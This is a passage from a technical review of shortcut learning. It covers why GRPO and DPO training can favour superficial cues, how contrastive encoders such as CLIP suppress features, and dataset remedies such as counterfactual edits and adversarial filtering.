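The rule's probability falls from 0.100 to 0.098 because its logit rises less than the shortcut's. With repeated updates, it keeps falling to about 0.03 before it starts to rise. The rule eventually overtakes the shortcut because its reward is slightly higher, but this takes several hundred steps.

In the right-hand columns, the training questions have changed so that the shortcut's average reward is only 0.25, the same as guessing among four options. The mean reward is also 0.25, so the shortcut's logit does not change. The rule's logit rises more than twice as fast as before, and the rule's probability increases from the first step. The model's initial tendencies and update formula are the same in both cases, and only the shortcut's reward differs.

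Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a more general model of this kind, in which a language model first chooses a reasoning pattern and then produces an answer with a success rate that depends on the pattern. They prove that training can converge on the pattern with the highest success rate. Convergence is quick if the model starts out reasoning fairly well. Otherwise, training may first go through a slow stage, which supervised fine-tuning on good examples beforehand can shorten. The theorem gives reason to expect training to settle on a rule only if the rule succeeds more often than every shortcut. In Chu and colleagues' card game, the rule did not succeed more often than the shortcut of always giving the king the same value.

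### Groups that carry no correctness signal

The calculation above uses exact averages. In practice GRPO estimates them from a group of $G$ answers to each prompt, and it can compare right answers with wrong ones only if the group contains both. If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of such a mixed group is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the answers are right and that all are wrong, the two cases in which every advantage is zero.

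| Chance that one answer is right | Mixed, 8 answers | Mixed, 16 answers | Mixed, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (or 99%) | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% (or 95%) | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% (or 90%) | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to published success rates for about 216,000 mathematics problems and estimated that 44 percent of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. These groups can still change the model a little because the penalty for drifting from the reference model remains (*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, 2026), but that penalty carries no information about which answers are correct.

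Shortcuts make the problem worse than one would expect from average accuracy. If a model has a 95 percent chance of answering each prompt correctly, about a third of its groups of eight answers to the same prompt contain both right and wrong answers. But if it always uses a shortcut that works on 95 percent of prompts, it gets all eight answers right on those prompts and all eight wrong on the rest. No group is mixed, so GRPO gets no correctness signal, even though the data contain conflict examples.

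This differs from cross-entropy. In the logistic regression, conflict examples produced the largest gradients when the classifier was confidently wrong, whereas under GRPO they produce a gradient only if the model sometimes tries something other than the shortcut. In the three-strategy example, a conflict prompt has a 57 percent chance of producing a mixed group of eight at the start, when the rule's probability is 10 percent. That chance falls to about 22 percent by the time the rule's probability has dropped to 3 percent.

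GRPO gives rare successes a lot of weight. If only one answer out of eight is right, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that a right answer reached by luck gets the same weight, so the update may strengthen bad reasoning.

A larger group gives more signal but takes more computing. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses "starvation" to refer to groups with equal rewards, not competition between cues. It gets signal from these groups by scoring every right answer +1 and every wrong one −1, instead of comparing rewards with the group's mean. A group of eight wrong answers then makes all of them less likely. This would discourage a shortcut on conflict prompts, although it gives the model no information about what to do instead. In a group of eight right answers, it would strengthen whatever strategy produced them, including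 a shortcut.

### What these models leave out

The largest omission in these accounts is how the network's internal representation changes during training. The logistic regression keeps the cue sizes fixed at 1 and 3, and the NTK analyses treat a network's features as nearly fixed. Real networks build new features as they train, so a rule that is hard to extract at the start may become easy later. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof allows for this, but only for one small network and one artificial task.

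Pretraining matters for the same reason. A language model pretrained on text about card games does not begin fine-tuning with zero weights, and it may already have a strong representation of what the rule requires. In the worked example, swapping the cue sizes, so that the rule cue has size 3 and the shortcut size 1, reverses the result. The first pushes are then 1.5 and 0.45, in favour of the rule. So one model could learn a shortcut and another the rule from the same training data. But pretraining doesn't always favour the rule. Hermann and colleagues found that image classifiers pretrained on a large photograph collection still relied on the background to recognise birds.

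The policy-gradient example treats strategies as separate, with fixed rewards. A real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one can make the model better or worse at another. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly changed how often a model used each reasoning pattern, while the success rates of individual patterns often stayed about the same. Their experiments covered only a few arithmetic and mathematics tasks. Longer or more varied training might also make the model better at applying the rule.

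Applying the theorems also requires specifying what the cues are. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. Pezeshki and colleagues define features as mathematical directions in the network's response to its data, but these directions need not correspond to concepts such as "shape" or "the value of the king". Nobody can yet list the cues in a large language model's training data with their sizes and reliabilities, so the theorems cannot predict which shortcut the model will learn.

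## Proofs and experiments on contrastive representation learning

When an easy cue is enough to find the match, training with InfoNCE can lead to feature suppression. Researchers have studied this by proving theorems and by planting easy cues in images and captions.

### Ten colours and ten shapes

Suppose every picture shows one object in one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, with all combinations equally common. The encoder has to pick out a picture's match from among 255 random negatives. If it represents only colour, it can rule out about nine tenths of the negatives, but it can't distinguish the other 25 or so from the match. If it also represents shape, only about 2.5 remain on average.

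The table shows this, along with the average loss for an idealised encoder that rules out any negative that differs from the anchor in a feature the encoder represents. The last two columns cover a second case, in which every negative has the same colour as the anchor.

| What the encoder represents | Random negatives left | Loss | Same-colour negatives left | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 255 | 5.5 | 255 | 5.5 |
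| Colour | 25.5 | 3.3 | 255 | 5.5 |
| Shape | 25.5 | 3.3 | 25.5 | 3.3 |
| Colour and shape | 2.5 | 1.2 | 25.5 | 3.3 |

With random negatives, the loss is lowest if the encoder represents both features. But learning shape helps less when colour already rules out most of the negatives. If the objects came in 10,000 distinguishable shades, colour alone would rule out all but an average of 0.03 negatives, so learning shape would barely lower the loss.

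### When a perfect encoder can lose a feature

Robinson and colleagues proved an exact version of this. They treat a picture as a set of independent features and its representation as a point on a sphere. An encoder *suppresses* a feature if its representations have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, so the value can't be worked out from the representation. It *distinguishes* a feature if it always maps different values to separate regions of the sphere.

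Their Proposition 1 states that, for any feature, one encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it can both reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss. The proof assumes that:

- the number of negatives goes to infinity;
- the encoder can be any function, however complicated;
- the picture determines the value of every feature, and random alterations never make two different pictures look the same;
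- each feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the representation.

With infinitely many negatives, the loss (minus a constant) splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^{+})\|^2+\mathbb{E}_{x^{+}}\log\mathbb{E}_{x^{-}}\,e^{f(x^{+})^{\top}f(x^{-})/\tau}$$

The first part of the loss is lowest when both versions of a picture get the same representation, and the second when the representations of different pictures spread evenly over the sphere. An encoder that outputs only the colour, and so suppresses shape, minimises both parts, because the colour can still be recovered after the picture is altered and the colours already cover the sphere evenly. An encoder that outputs only the shape, and so suppresses colour, does equally well.

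The last assumption is the strongest, since it requires every feature to be rich enough to fill the whole representation by itself. Ten colours are not that rich, so the loss in the table still falls when the encoder adds shape. The proposition shows that a low loss does not guarantee that the encoder has kept a particular feature, but it does not establish whether training on a given dataset will lose features or which of the equally good encoders it will find.

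### Negatives that share a feature

In the same-colour case, an encoder would discard colour because it doesn't help find the match and encoding it takes up space on the sphere. If the encoder put red pictures in one region and blue pictures in another, the red pictures it has to tell apart would be crowded together.

Proposition 2 makes this precise by adding an assumption to those of Proposition 1. Within each comparison, the anchor, its match and all the negatives must have the same value for some set of features, though that value may change between comparisons. Every encoder that minimises the loss then suppresses those features. Real batches rarely meet this condition exactly, and in the ten-shape example a real encoder could have enough spare room to keep colour with only a small increase in loss.

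### Trading one feature for another

Robinson and colleagues tested these ideas in trained networks using Trifeature, a set of 100,000 generated images, each with one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. They trained encoders with SimCLR, a common contrastive method that takes its negatives from the same batch, but left out its usual random recolouring so that colour remained a reliable cue. They then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict each feature from its representations, a test known as *linear readout*. Each image in a second dataset, STL-digits, was a photograph of an object with nine copies of a handwritten digit stamped over it.

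Among 33 Trifeature encoders, those with a lower loss tended to have better readout of colour but worse readout of shape and texture. Among seven STL-digits encoders, those with a lower loss tended to have better readout of the digit but worse readout of the object. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss could therefore mean choosing a poor one for recognising objects. However, the researchers trained the encoders with different settings, including different temperatures, but calculated every loss at a temperature of 0.5. This may have favoured encoders trained near that temperature.

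The researchers made the matching task harder by lowering the temperature and by sampling more *hard negatives*, which are negatives whose representations already resemble the anchor's. Encoders trained on easy versions of the task represented colour well and the other features badly. Making the task harder improved how they represented shape and texture but worsened how they represented colour. On STL-digits, the easiest settings left the object harder to read from the encoders' representations than before training.

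Proposition 2 may explain this. If an encoder relies on colour, the negatives that most resemble the anchor tend to share the anchor's colour, so concentrating on them moves training towards the same-colour case.

### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues designed *implicit feature modification* to improve how a model represents neglected features without worsening how it represents the others. At each training step, the program encodes the anchor, the match and the negatives and computes InfoNCE as usual. It then moves the match's representation a small distance $\varepsilon$ away from the anchor's, and each negative's representation the same distance towards the anchor's. These shifts raise the loss more than any others of the same size. The program computes the loss again on the shifted representations and trains on the average of the two losses.

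The best direction for each shift always lies along the anchor's representation, so the program does not have to search for it. In practice it just subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the match's score $s^{+}$ and adds $\varepsilon$ to each negative's score $s_i^{-}$:

$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\log\frac{e^{(s^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(s_i^{-}+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

In the earlier InfoNCE example, a match that scored 0.8 against nine negatives at 0.2 had a probability of 98 percent at a temperature of 0.1. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the scores become 0.7 and 0.3, and the probability drops to 86 percent. The gradient on the match's score is proportional to one minus this probability, so it becomes more than six times as large. A pair that the encoder has almost solved by colour therefore still produces a gradient from which the encoder can learn other features.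 This counteracts the same fading of the gradient that causes gradient starvation in classifiers.

On Trifeature, the method improved the readout of all three features at each of the three temperatures tested. On STL-digits, it improved object readout only slightly and did not harm digit readout. The gains were also small on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where accuracy rose from 80.4 to 81.1 percent at best. The method helped more with lung scans, where the share of variance explained in one measure of breathing rose from 57 to 62 percent, though some of the other improvements were not statistically significant.

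Implicit feature modification requires the match's similarity score to exceed the negatives' scores by an extra $2\varepsilon$, whichever features the encoder uses, so it does not specifically target shortcuts. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no direct way to tell which features a shift has removed.

### Which encoder training finds

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, argue that an encoder can get stuck before it has learned every useful feature. They start with the best possible encoder for a representation that is too short to hold everything about a picture. Lengthening the representation with zeros leaves all the similarities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. They prove that the gradient is also zero at this point, so gradient descent does not train the encoder to use the extra space.

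The proof shows that such a point is either a local minimum or a saddle point, and random noise in training can move an encoder off a saddle point. But moving would lower the loss only slightly, since the best achievable loss hardly improves once a representation has more than about 200 numbers.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, attribute the loss of features to a bias toward small weights, much like the simplicity bias of classifiers. They study a linear encoder with a contrastive loss that is simpler to analyse than InfoNCE. When the representation has too few dimensions for all the features, the encoder with the smallest weights among those with the lowest loss keeps the features that vary most between pictures. It can therefore drop the object's class, even though another encoder with equally low loss keeps it.

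If so, a longer representation should help. Xue and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They added two random bits to each picture as an easy cue. Widening the network, which also lengthened the representation, raised accuracy on subclasses from 34 to 77 percent.

But a longer representation does not always solve the problem. Xue and colleagues also prove that the smallest-weight encoder loses the class, however long the representation is, if each picture has its own irrelevant feature, such as a unique background, and the random alterations disturb the class but leave that feature intact. This fits an experiment by Li and colleagues, who put handwritten digits on varied photographic backgrounds. After SimCLR training, the digits could be read from the representation with about 16 percent accuracy whether it had 512 numbers or 1,024, compared with about 10 percent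 for guessing.

The same theory covers *class collapse*, a problem in supervised contrastive learning, which treats any two pictures with the same label as a match. If the only labels are "dog" and "cat", the encoder may stop distinguishing fluffy dogs from smooth-haired ones. Xue and colleagues prove that the solution with the smallest weights fails to distinguish them on new pictures, while other solutions with the same training loss still can.

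They also trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using only 20 broader labels. Accuracy at reading out the 100 classes from the network improved during the first 200 passes through the data and then fell, so the network had learned distinctions that it later lost. Adding the ordinary contrastive loss, which ignores the labels, raised the final accuracy from 26 to 41 percent. The theorems would fully explain these results only if training tends to find the smallest-weight solution, and Xue and colleagues say that whether it does is still an open question for losses of this type.

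### Planted cues and natural photographs

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) planted cues whose strength they could control. In one dataset, they gave each picture a random number, stored in extra image channels and identical in both versions of the picture. A number only a few bits long was enough to stop the encoder from learning useful features of the picture itself.

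Eight bits allow 256 numbers, so on average only about one of 255 random negatives shares the anchor's number. It would take about 6,500 negatives for 25 to share its number, as 25 shared its colour, and every extra bit doubles that figure. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the batch size needed grows exponentially with the number of bits. The extra bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to reconstruct its input.

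In another dataset, each picture contained a small digit and a second digit. As the second digit grew from the same size as the first to four times as wide, the accuracy of reading the small digit from SimCLR's representation fell from 99 to 20 percent at one temperature and from 98 to 40 percent at a lower one. With supervised training, accuracy stayed at 99 percent.

Chen and colleagues also found that adding digits to ImageNet photographs sharply reduced SimCLR's ability to recognise the objects, but hardly affected supervised training. SimCLR could use the digits to help find the match, whereas the supervised network had to predict the object, and the digits were of little or no use for that. The result therefore does not show that cross-entropy is less prone to shortcuts.

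Planting a cue lets researchers draw causal conclusions, because they can change the cue's strength without changing the rest of the image. But it cannot show how common or how strong such cues are in natural data. A number in a separate channel is easier to detect than almost anything in a photograph, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic.

The results also depend on how researchers combine the features. STL-digits and Li and colleagues' dataset use the same kinds of digits and photographs, but digits suppressed objects in STL-digits, while backgrounds suppressed digits in the other dataset. One possible reason is that each STL-digits picture contains nine copies of the same digit, so almost any crop includes it. The training method matters too. In *Learning the Unlearned* (2024), readout of photographs combined with digits was 10 percent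 with SimCLR but 77 percent with MoCo-v2, which draws its negatives from a stored queue.

There is also some evidence of shortcut learning on photographs without planted cues. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder can often match them without recognising the object. SimCLR normally prevents this by randomly changing the colours. When Li and colleagues removed this step, SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.9 to 45.7 percent.

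They also tested encoders on photographs of faces. The readout of ethnicity reached 62 percent for SimCLR and 69 percent for a supervised network. The gaps were larger for age, at 44 against 55 percent, and for gender, at 78 against 92 percent. Features related to ethnicity may have suppressed those for age and gender, but without a planted cue this effect is hard to separate from the general disadvantage of training without labels.

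Li and colleagues reduced these losses by also training the encoder to fill in missing patches of the picture, which it can't do well if its representation has discarded what was there. Readout of the digits on photographic backgrounds rose from about 15 to 88 percent, while readout of the backgrounds fell by only about two percentage points. On the faces, readout of gender rose to 87 percent.

### What images and captions share

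CLIP, a model from OpenAI, applies contrastive learning to images and captions from the web. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and learns to match each image with its own caption. Details that appear in only one format, such as the exact lighting of a photograph, do not help with matching, so training does little to make the encoders keep them. Training favors keeping whatever the image and caption share, even if it is a meaningless coincidence.

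Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested this by adding the same unique number to each image and its captions. The number appeared as handwritten digits across the top of the image and as extra tokens at the end of each caption. They fine-tuned CLIP and trained VSE++, a smaller model, from scratch.

Both models matched images and captions perfectly when the test items also had numbers. The table shows their scores on test items without numbers. Each score adds up the percentages of searches that found a correct match in the first one, five and ten results, for both image-to-caption and caption-to-image searches, so the maximum is 600. The table gives two scores where the researchers retrained a model for the second remedy and got a noticeably different score.

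| Model and dataset | No numbers in training | Numbers in training | Numbers, with caption reconstruction | Numbers, with implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 544 | 436 | 464 | 495 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447 | 149 or 159 | 223 | 236 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409 | 3 | 275 | 3 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 364 | 1 | 71 | 1 |

Fine-tuning with numbers on both the images and the captions made CLIP lose some of its earlier ability to match content, and VSE++ learned almost nothing except the numbers. Numbers on only the images or only the captions did little or no harm, so the damage did not come simply from the numbers hiding useful content. The damage grew as bits were added to the numbers, so a cue could cause harm without uniquely identifying every pair.

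Caption reconstruction, which trains the text encoder to keep enough information to predict another language model's representation of the caption, helped both models. Implicit feature modification helped only CLIP. One possible reason is that CLIP already had useful features from its original training, while VSE++ had to learn them from scratch and the planted number left little training pressure to do so. Neither remedy fully restored the performance achieved by training without numbers.

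Bleeker and colleagues also argue that contrastive training loses information when an image has several captions. For example, one image might have the captions "a couple of boats and a red car" and "a couple of boats and car on a street". They assume that each training step removes everything the current caption leaves out, so matching the image with the first caption suppresses the street. From this they prove that the image encoder will not keep everything the captions describe. The assumption is strong, because training also matches the image with the second caption, and representing both the street and the car's color can then lower the loss.

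### Word order and hard-negative captions

An encoder can also match real captions to images without learning much of what they mean. In a typical batch, only one caption mentions both a horse and grass, so the words alone are enough to find it and the encoder does not need to know which one is eating the other. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether this is how CLIP and three similar models work. ("Bag of words" means a representation that records which words occur but not their order.)

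The researchers first shuffled the words of the captions in two standard retrieval tests. Most of the models did only slightly worse, so a high score on these tests does not show that a model uses word order. They then built more than 50,000 test cases in which the wrong captions contained the same words as the right one. In the relation test, a model had to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Most models scored near or below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

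Yuksekgonul and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP with hard negatives and called the resulting model NegCLIP. For each caption, they made a false one by swapping words or phrases, such as two nouns, and added it to the batch. They also added images that closely resembled the batch's images, along with their captions.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object does what, or is where | 50% | 63% | 81% |
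| Which object has which property | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Original or reordered caption, COCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Original or reordered caption, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

The swapped captions work like the same-colour negatives. They use the same words as the correct caption, so the encoder can rule them out only by how the words are arranged. But Proposition 2 suggests that if they were the only negatives, the encoder could lose information about which words occur. NegCLIP avoids this by also keeping the ordinary captions in the batch, and it did about as well as CLIP on standard classification and retrieval tests.

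The largest gains, in choosing between original and reordered captions, are also the hardest to interpret because many reordered captions are ungrammatical, such as "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair". A text encoder could learn to give such captions low scores whatever the image shows, which would be a new shortcut. A partial-input test that hid the image would reveal this. Some items in the relation test could also be answered without the image, because a horse eating grass is more plausible than grass eating a horse.

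*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) also suggests that CLIP retains some information about word order, and locates the problem in the comparison between image and text rather than within either format. CLIP may therefore fail a matching test because its two encoders represent an arrangement in ways that are not aligned, even if each of them represents it. That would be a failure to transfer between formats, not feature suppression in Robinson and colleagues' sense.

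### Animals against unusual backgrounds

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues looked for natural shortcuts in CLIP. Their test, CounterAnimal, compares photographs of each kind of animal on two backgrounds, one on which a CLIP model does well and one on which it does badly, such as snow and grass for polar bears. CLIP models with other architectures and training data also did worse on the second background, but the change affected networks trained on ImageNet labels much less.

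This is evidence that models trained on image–text pairs learn some natural background cues, but it is weaker evidence that contrastive training makes models rely on backgrounds more than supervised training does. The researchers chose the backgrounds because a CLIP model had trouble with them, so the test favours models whose weaknesses differ from CLIP's. Older tests had the opposite bias, because their designers had often looked for pictures that ImageNet networks got wrong. The models also learned from different collections of photographs, in which different backgrounds may go with each animal. A fairer comparison would train both kinds of model on the same images and choose the backgrounds without using either kind's errors.

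## Experiments with training data that make a shortcut unprofitable

In the three-strategy example, the policy gradient strengthened the rule from the first step once the shortcut earned no more reward than guessing. Researchers can create this condition by changing the training examples, without changing the loss. The cue alone must predict the answer no better than guessing, and the rule must still determine the answer in a form the model can learn. In the card puzzle, for instance, a designer could vary the king's value from prompt to prompt.

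The two requirements can conflict. Suppose a sentence has the label 1 if exactly one of two words appears in it, and all four combinations are equally common. As with the inputs in LaBonte and Muthukumar's task, neither word predicts the label by itself. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) uses this function, known as XOR, to show that balancing can go too far. If a designer also balanced pairs of words, each combination would have both labels equally often, and the data would contain nothing to learn.

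### Wrong answers that complete another relation

In *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) removed a shortcut from a multiple-choice puzzle by changing only the wrong answers. Each puzzle has a source sequence of three pictures, a target sequence of two pictures and four candidates for its missing third picture. The source sequence follows one of four relations, such as a steady progression in the number of shapes. The model has to pick the candidate that makes the target sequence follow the same relation, which may apply to a different property, or *domain*, such as the colour of lines.

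In the ordinary training data, the wrong answers had random values in the target domain, so they seldom completed any relation. A model could ignore the source sequence and look for the one candidate that did complete a relation. In the contrasting data, each wrong answer completed a relation different from the one in the source. All four candidates therefore fit the target, and the model needed the source to choose between them.

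Hill and colleagues checked this with a partial-input test, training a model without the source sequence. It reached 97 percent accuracy on the ordinary data, as high as the training accuracy of a model given the full input. On the contrasting data it reached 32 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, which suggests that the contrasting data still contained some weaker cue.

The contrasting data also improved transfer. The model trained on contrasting data scored 83 percent on combinations of source and target domain that were absent from training, and the model trained on ordinary data scored 58 percent. (The paper's appendix gives 87 and 48 percent for what appears to be the same comparison.) On interpolation, which tests values between those used in training, the scores were 93 and 45 percent. All these test questions had contrasting wrong answers. The table uses the appendix figures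 and adds test questions with ordinary wrong answers.

| Test | Wrong answers in the test | Trained on contrasting data | Trained on ordinary data | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New domain pairs | Contrasting | 87% | 48% | 88% |
| New domain pairs | Ordinary | 70% | 82% | 79% |
| Interpolation | Contrasting | 93% | 45% | 89% |
| Interpolation | Ordinary | 65% | 89% | 87% |
| Values beyond the training range | Contrasting | 62% | 43% | 56% |
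| Values beyond the training range | Ordinary | 45% | 44% | 39% |

Training on contrasting data lowered accuracy on the ordinary interpolation questions from 89 to 65 percent. A model that had fully learned the rule would lose no accuracy on these questions, because the right answer is still the one that completes the source's relation. The model may have learned to tell the four relations apart without learning to reject a picture that completes none of them, since its training data included no such pictures. Mixing the two kinds of question in training recovered most of the lost accuracy.

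Hill and colleagues trained the network with cross-entropy on its scores for the four candidates under both kinds of data, so the loss cannot explain the difference. Despite the word "contrasting", they did not use InfoNCE or compare losses. The wrong answers play a similar role to hard negatives in contrastive learning. Hill and colleagues describe their method as independent of the exact loss, although they did not try it with others.

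To write contrasting answers, a designer has to know which relations the puzzles use. Hill and colleagues tried to remove that requirement in a second task, which applied functions such as the minimum or the sum to lists of numbers. Training with hand-built contrasting answers gave 89 percent accuracy on new domain pairs, and training with random ones gave 25 percent, which is chance. One automatic method generated many random answers and trained only on those the model scored highest, which gave 77 percent. Another trained a second network to generate plausible wrong answers and gave 62 percent. The first method's accuracy fell from 77 to 43 percent when the researchers removed random answers that happened to fit another function, so much of its success came from generating, by chance, the answers a designer would have written.

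### Balanced pairs of pictures

Partial-input tests also revealed shortcuts in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a photograph. In the first version of VQA, a popular dataset for this task, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41 percent of questions beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", "yes" was correct 87 percent of the time. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they mostly asked about things that were there.

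Even if all answers were equally common across the dataset, a model could still use the wording of each question to guess the answer. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, therefore balanced the answers to each question. They showed a worker a question, its picture and the 24 most similar pictures in the collection, and the worker picked one of the 24 for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new picture, and the most common reply became its label. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already balanced the answers to individual yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes.

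Workers found no suitable picture for 22 percent of the questions. In about 9 percent of cases, the new label was the same as the old one. The table shows how balancing affected three ways of answering.

| Method | Original training and test data | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 27% | 24% | 24% |
| Network that sees only the question | 48% | 41% | 43% |
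| Best network with question and picture | 60% | 54% | 59% |

The balanced training set was about twice as large as the original. With balanced sets of the original size, the best network scored 56 percent, so part of its recovery came from more data. Seeing the picture raised the score by 12 points on the original data and 16 on the balanced data, which suggests that the network relied on pictures more with the balanced data.

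A network that answers without the picture gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair, and that answer can be right for one of them. Pairing therefore only limits such a network to about half, which is why it can still score 43 percent on a balanced dataset. The designers would have needed many more pictures for each question to reduce the score to that of a guess among all possible answers.

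### Counterfactual edits

Text is easier to edit than photographs. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

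A small recurrent network trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 79 percent on original test reviews and 56 percent on edited ones. When trained only on edited reviews, it scored 63 percent on originals and 89 percent on edited ones. Training on both raised the scores to 82 percent on originals and 92 percent on edited reviews.

The reversal makes sense if the network used cues such as genre. Suppose most horror reviews in the original data are negative. After editing, most are positive, so the edited reviews contain the same shortcut in reverse. Combining the two sets removes the shortcut because the words left unchanged in each review then appear once with each label. BERT, a larger pretrained model, lost less accuracy when trained on one kind of review and tested on the other.

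SNLI had a known shortcut because workers tend to use certain words when they write contradictions. A network given only the hypothesis scored 69 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. A hypothesis-only network trained on the combined data scored 44 percent.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found two problems with such edits. One is that each edit changes only part of what determines the answer. If the premise and hypothesis both say that two children are eating, changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis makes it false, and so does changing "two" to "three". If workers always change the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, and a model may learn to ignore it.

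Joshi and He prove this for a linear model whose rule depends on several features. If all the features are equally noisy and the edits change only those that carry less than about 77 percent of the rule's signal, the edited data can produce a larger test error than the original data. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,400 SNLI examples at a time, half of them edited in one particular way:

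| Test edits | Trained on unedited data | Trained on inserted words | Trained on replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 75% | 79% | 69% |
| Replaced words | 75% | 68% | 80% |
| Added or removed negation | 69% | 55% | 66% |

Including more kinds of edits while keeping the training set the same size raised accuracy on a different dataset for the same task. This supports the explanation that the edits were too uniform.

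The other problem is that the editors' habits create cues. In the crowdsourced edits of SNLI, the labels went with negation words, and with the number of words the two sentences shared, even more strongly than in standard datasets. A hypothesis-only test cannot detect the shared-word cue, because computing it takes both sentences. A low partial-input score therefore rules out only shortcuts that work on the visible part. (A high score has a limit too: it proves that the data contain a shortcut, but a model that sees the whole input may not use it.)

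*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) later tried to make the edits more varied by having a language model rewrite reviews more freely while keeping them similar to the originals. Training on the rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits.

A test can also use more than two versions of an example. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a *contrast set* as a sample of inputs close to an original example, with their correct labels. A model is *consistent* on the set only if it gets every member right. Consistency is stricter than average accuracy. A model that ignores the picture can score 50 percent on pairs of pictures with opposite answers by getting one picture in each pair right, but its consistency is zero.

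### Filtering out easy examples

All these methods add examples, whereas *adversarial filtering* removes them. *WinoGrande* (2019), a collection of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, introduced a version called AFLite. Earlier filters had to generate surplus examples and retrain a large model in every round. AFLite runs a large model once to turn each example into a list of numbers, then uses only simple linear classifiers.

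*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) applied AFLite to questions about the order of events. AFLite trained a logistic regression on a random part of the data and used it to predict the labels of the rest. It repeated this 20 times, then deleted any example that was labeled correctly in more than 80% of the rounds in which it was held out of training. The reasoning is that a linear classifier can label an example correctly this reliably only if the example contains a superficial cue.

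AFLite doesn't require the designer to know what the cue is, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that it removed examples with cues nobody had identified before. But AFLite removes examples that are easy to classify, and some are easy because the rule is simple. If the large model already represents the rule clearly, a linear classifier can use it to predict the label, and AFLite will delete good examples of the rule along with examples of the shortcut. It can also miss a shortcut that a linear classifier can't express.

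### Why preference training keeps weight on a cue

People who compare two answers often prefer the longer or more flattering one. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed what DPO learns from such comparisons. They assume that the model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes only the weights. Some features reflect the answer's real quality, which is the rule in this case, and others are superficial cues.

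DPO's loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where the margin $z$ is $\beta$ times how much the model has moved towards the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. When margins are small,

$$-\log\sigma(z)\approx\tfrac18(z-2)^2+\text{constant}.$$

Training then works like a least-squares fit that tries to give every pair a margin of 2, and it uses any feature that improves the fit. Take one quality feature and one cue, and let $\Delta_q$ and $\Delta_s$ be their values in the chosen answer minus their values in the rejected one. The best weight for the cue is a positive number times

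$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s]-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_q\Delta_s]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_q^2]}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_q].$$

If the cue is length, the left term is how much longer chosen answers are on average, and the right term is the part of that difference that quality already accounts for. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that a cue gets some weight if it differs on average between chosen and rejected answers or is correlated with quality, unless the two effects cancel.

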